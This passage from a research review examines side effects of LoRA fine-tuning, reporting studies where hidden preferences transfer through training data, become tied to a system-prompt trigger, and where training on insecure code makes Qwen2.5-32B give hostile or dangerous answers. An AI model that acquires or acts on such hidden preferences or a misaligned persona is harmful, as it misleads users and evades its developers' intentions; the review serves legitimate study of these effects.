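*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preference also became tied to other features the training examples shared. Every example included the same system prompt, which introduced the model as Qwen. With a rank-32 adapter, a preference for wolves appeared in 50 per cent of answers when the test used this prompt, but in only 13 per cent when the prompt was blank. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles.

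### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a low-rank adapter on a narrow task can also change how the model behaves on unrelated ones. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers, such as hostile or dangerous ones, 3.4 per cent of the time after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison of ranks, the rate fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64, while the share of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4 to 5.4 per cent.

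Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a harmful persona already present in the pretrained model. This would be an unwelcome form of similarity bias. The result for full fine-tuning stayed near zero across several learning rates, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain it.

The effect of rank is less certain, because the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters. Model size also mattered, as the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers no more than about 2 per cent of the time at every rank. Even full fine-tuning made the 32-billion-weight model misbehave broadly, in about a fifth of its answers, when the training data was openly harmful medical advice.

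### Bias inherited from pretraining

*BA-LoRA* (Chang, Chang and Wu, 2024) argues that LoRA can amplify biases from pretraining, because an adapter limited to a few directions of change may lack the capacity to correct them and may instead strengthen misleading correlations. Its method starts from PiSSA and adds three penalties, which keep the outputs close to the pretrained model's, discourage the model from collapsing onto a few answers, and concentrate the outputs in their strongest patterns.

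Their main evidence is that BA-LoRA beat PiSSA by an average of 3.26 points on T5, which was pretrained on noisier web text, compared with 1.11 points on RoBERTa, whose pretraining data was relatively clean. Chang, Chang and Wu acknowledge that the models also differ in architecture. Nearly all of the difference between the two gains comes from two of the five tasks, judging grammar and matching sentences. On the other three, the average gain was about 1.0 points on RoBERTa and 1.1 on T5. Ordinary LoRA scored 68.4 per cent on T5's sentence-matching task, the same as in the LoRA-GGPO comparison, so the larger gains on T5 may again come from fixing undertrained adapters.

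When RoBERTa was trained on data with three classes in a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1, the classes overlapped in the internal representations of the LoRA and PiSSA models but stayed separate with BA-LoRA. Neither this test nor the comparison of RoBERTa and T5 included full fine-tuning, so they show that BA-LoRA's penalties help but don't show that the low-rank bottleneck caused the problem. The most useful single penalty keeps outputs close to the pretrained model's, which is hard to explain if the main problem is bias inherited from pretraining.

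*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the fairness of LoRA and full fine-tuning across groups defined by gender, race or religion, in tasks that included hate-speech detection and face classification. LoRA was less fair in some cases and equally fair or fairer in others, with no consistent pattern. The rank had little effect on fairness. In one case where LoRA was less fair, the difference disappeared with a stronger pretrained model.

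Other direct comparisons are also evidence against LoRA generally amplifying bias. In *BA-DPO* (2026), a small model trained on biased preference data scored 0.95 and 0.99 on two measures of the bias with LoRA at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and 0.96 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. Raising LoRA's rate another fourfold amplified the bias more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) trained three small models on narrow sets of documents and found clear traces of the documents' subject under both methods, slightly stronger with full fine-tuning.

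### Consequences for mixed data

None of these experiments varied the number of sources while keeping the amount of data fixed, so any conclusion about heterogeneous data is an inference. If all sources carry the same weak signal, a low-rank adapter may learn it at the expense of details specific to one source. Suppose a training set covers law, medicine and cooking equally, and one language model wrote all the answers. The model's habits and hidden preferences may appear throughout the set, while the details of each subject appear in only a third of it. The compression argument supports the same inference. If a feature must appear in 10,000 examples before encoding it saves more bits than it uses, the training set needs 30,000 examples when only one source in three contains that feature.

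By the same reasoning, mixing sources should weaken an unwanted pattern that appears in only one of them. Feng and colleagues tested a related case by taking answers from a teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan and replacing some of them with clean ones. Raising the share of clean answers weakened the transfer at every rank, but full fine-tuning still transferred the preference less than any adapter did.

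A model may learn some sources better than others even if it trains on equal amounts of data from each. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that a model can do worse on one group in balanced data because the other group's patterns are simpler for it to learn.

Held-out loss may not reveal a hidden preference, even when measured separately for each source, because held-out examples from the same mixture also contain the shared signal. Asking the model questions unrelated to the training data can reveal the preference.

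Changing the mixture may also help. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes repeating or rephrasing examples that contain hard-to-learn features. In the ten-source example, doubling one source's share to 20 per cent would raise the average saving from its private direction to 0.2, compared with 0.16 from the shared direction. A rank-1 adapter would then learn the private direction instead.
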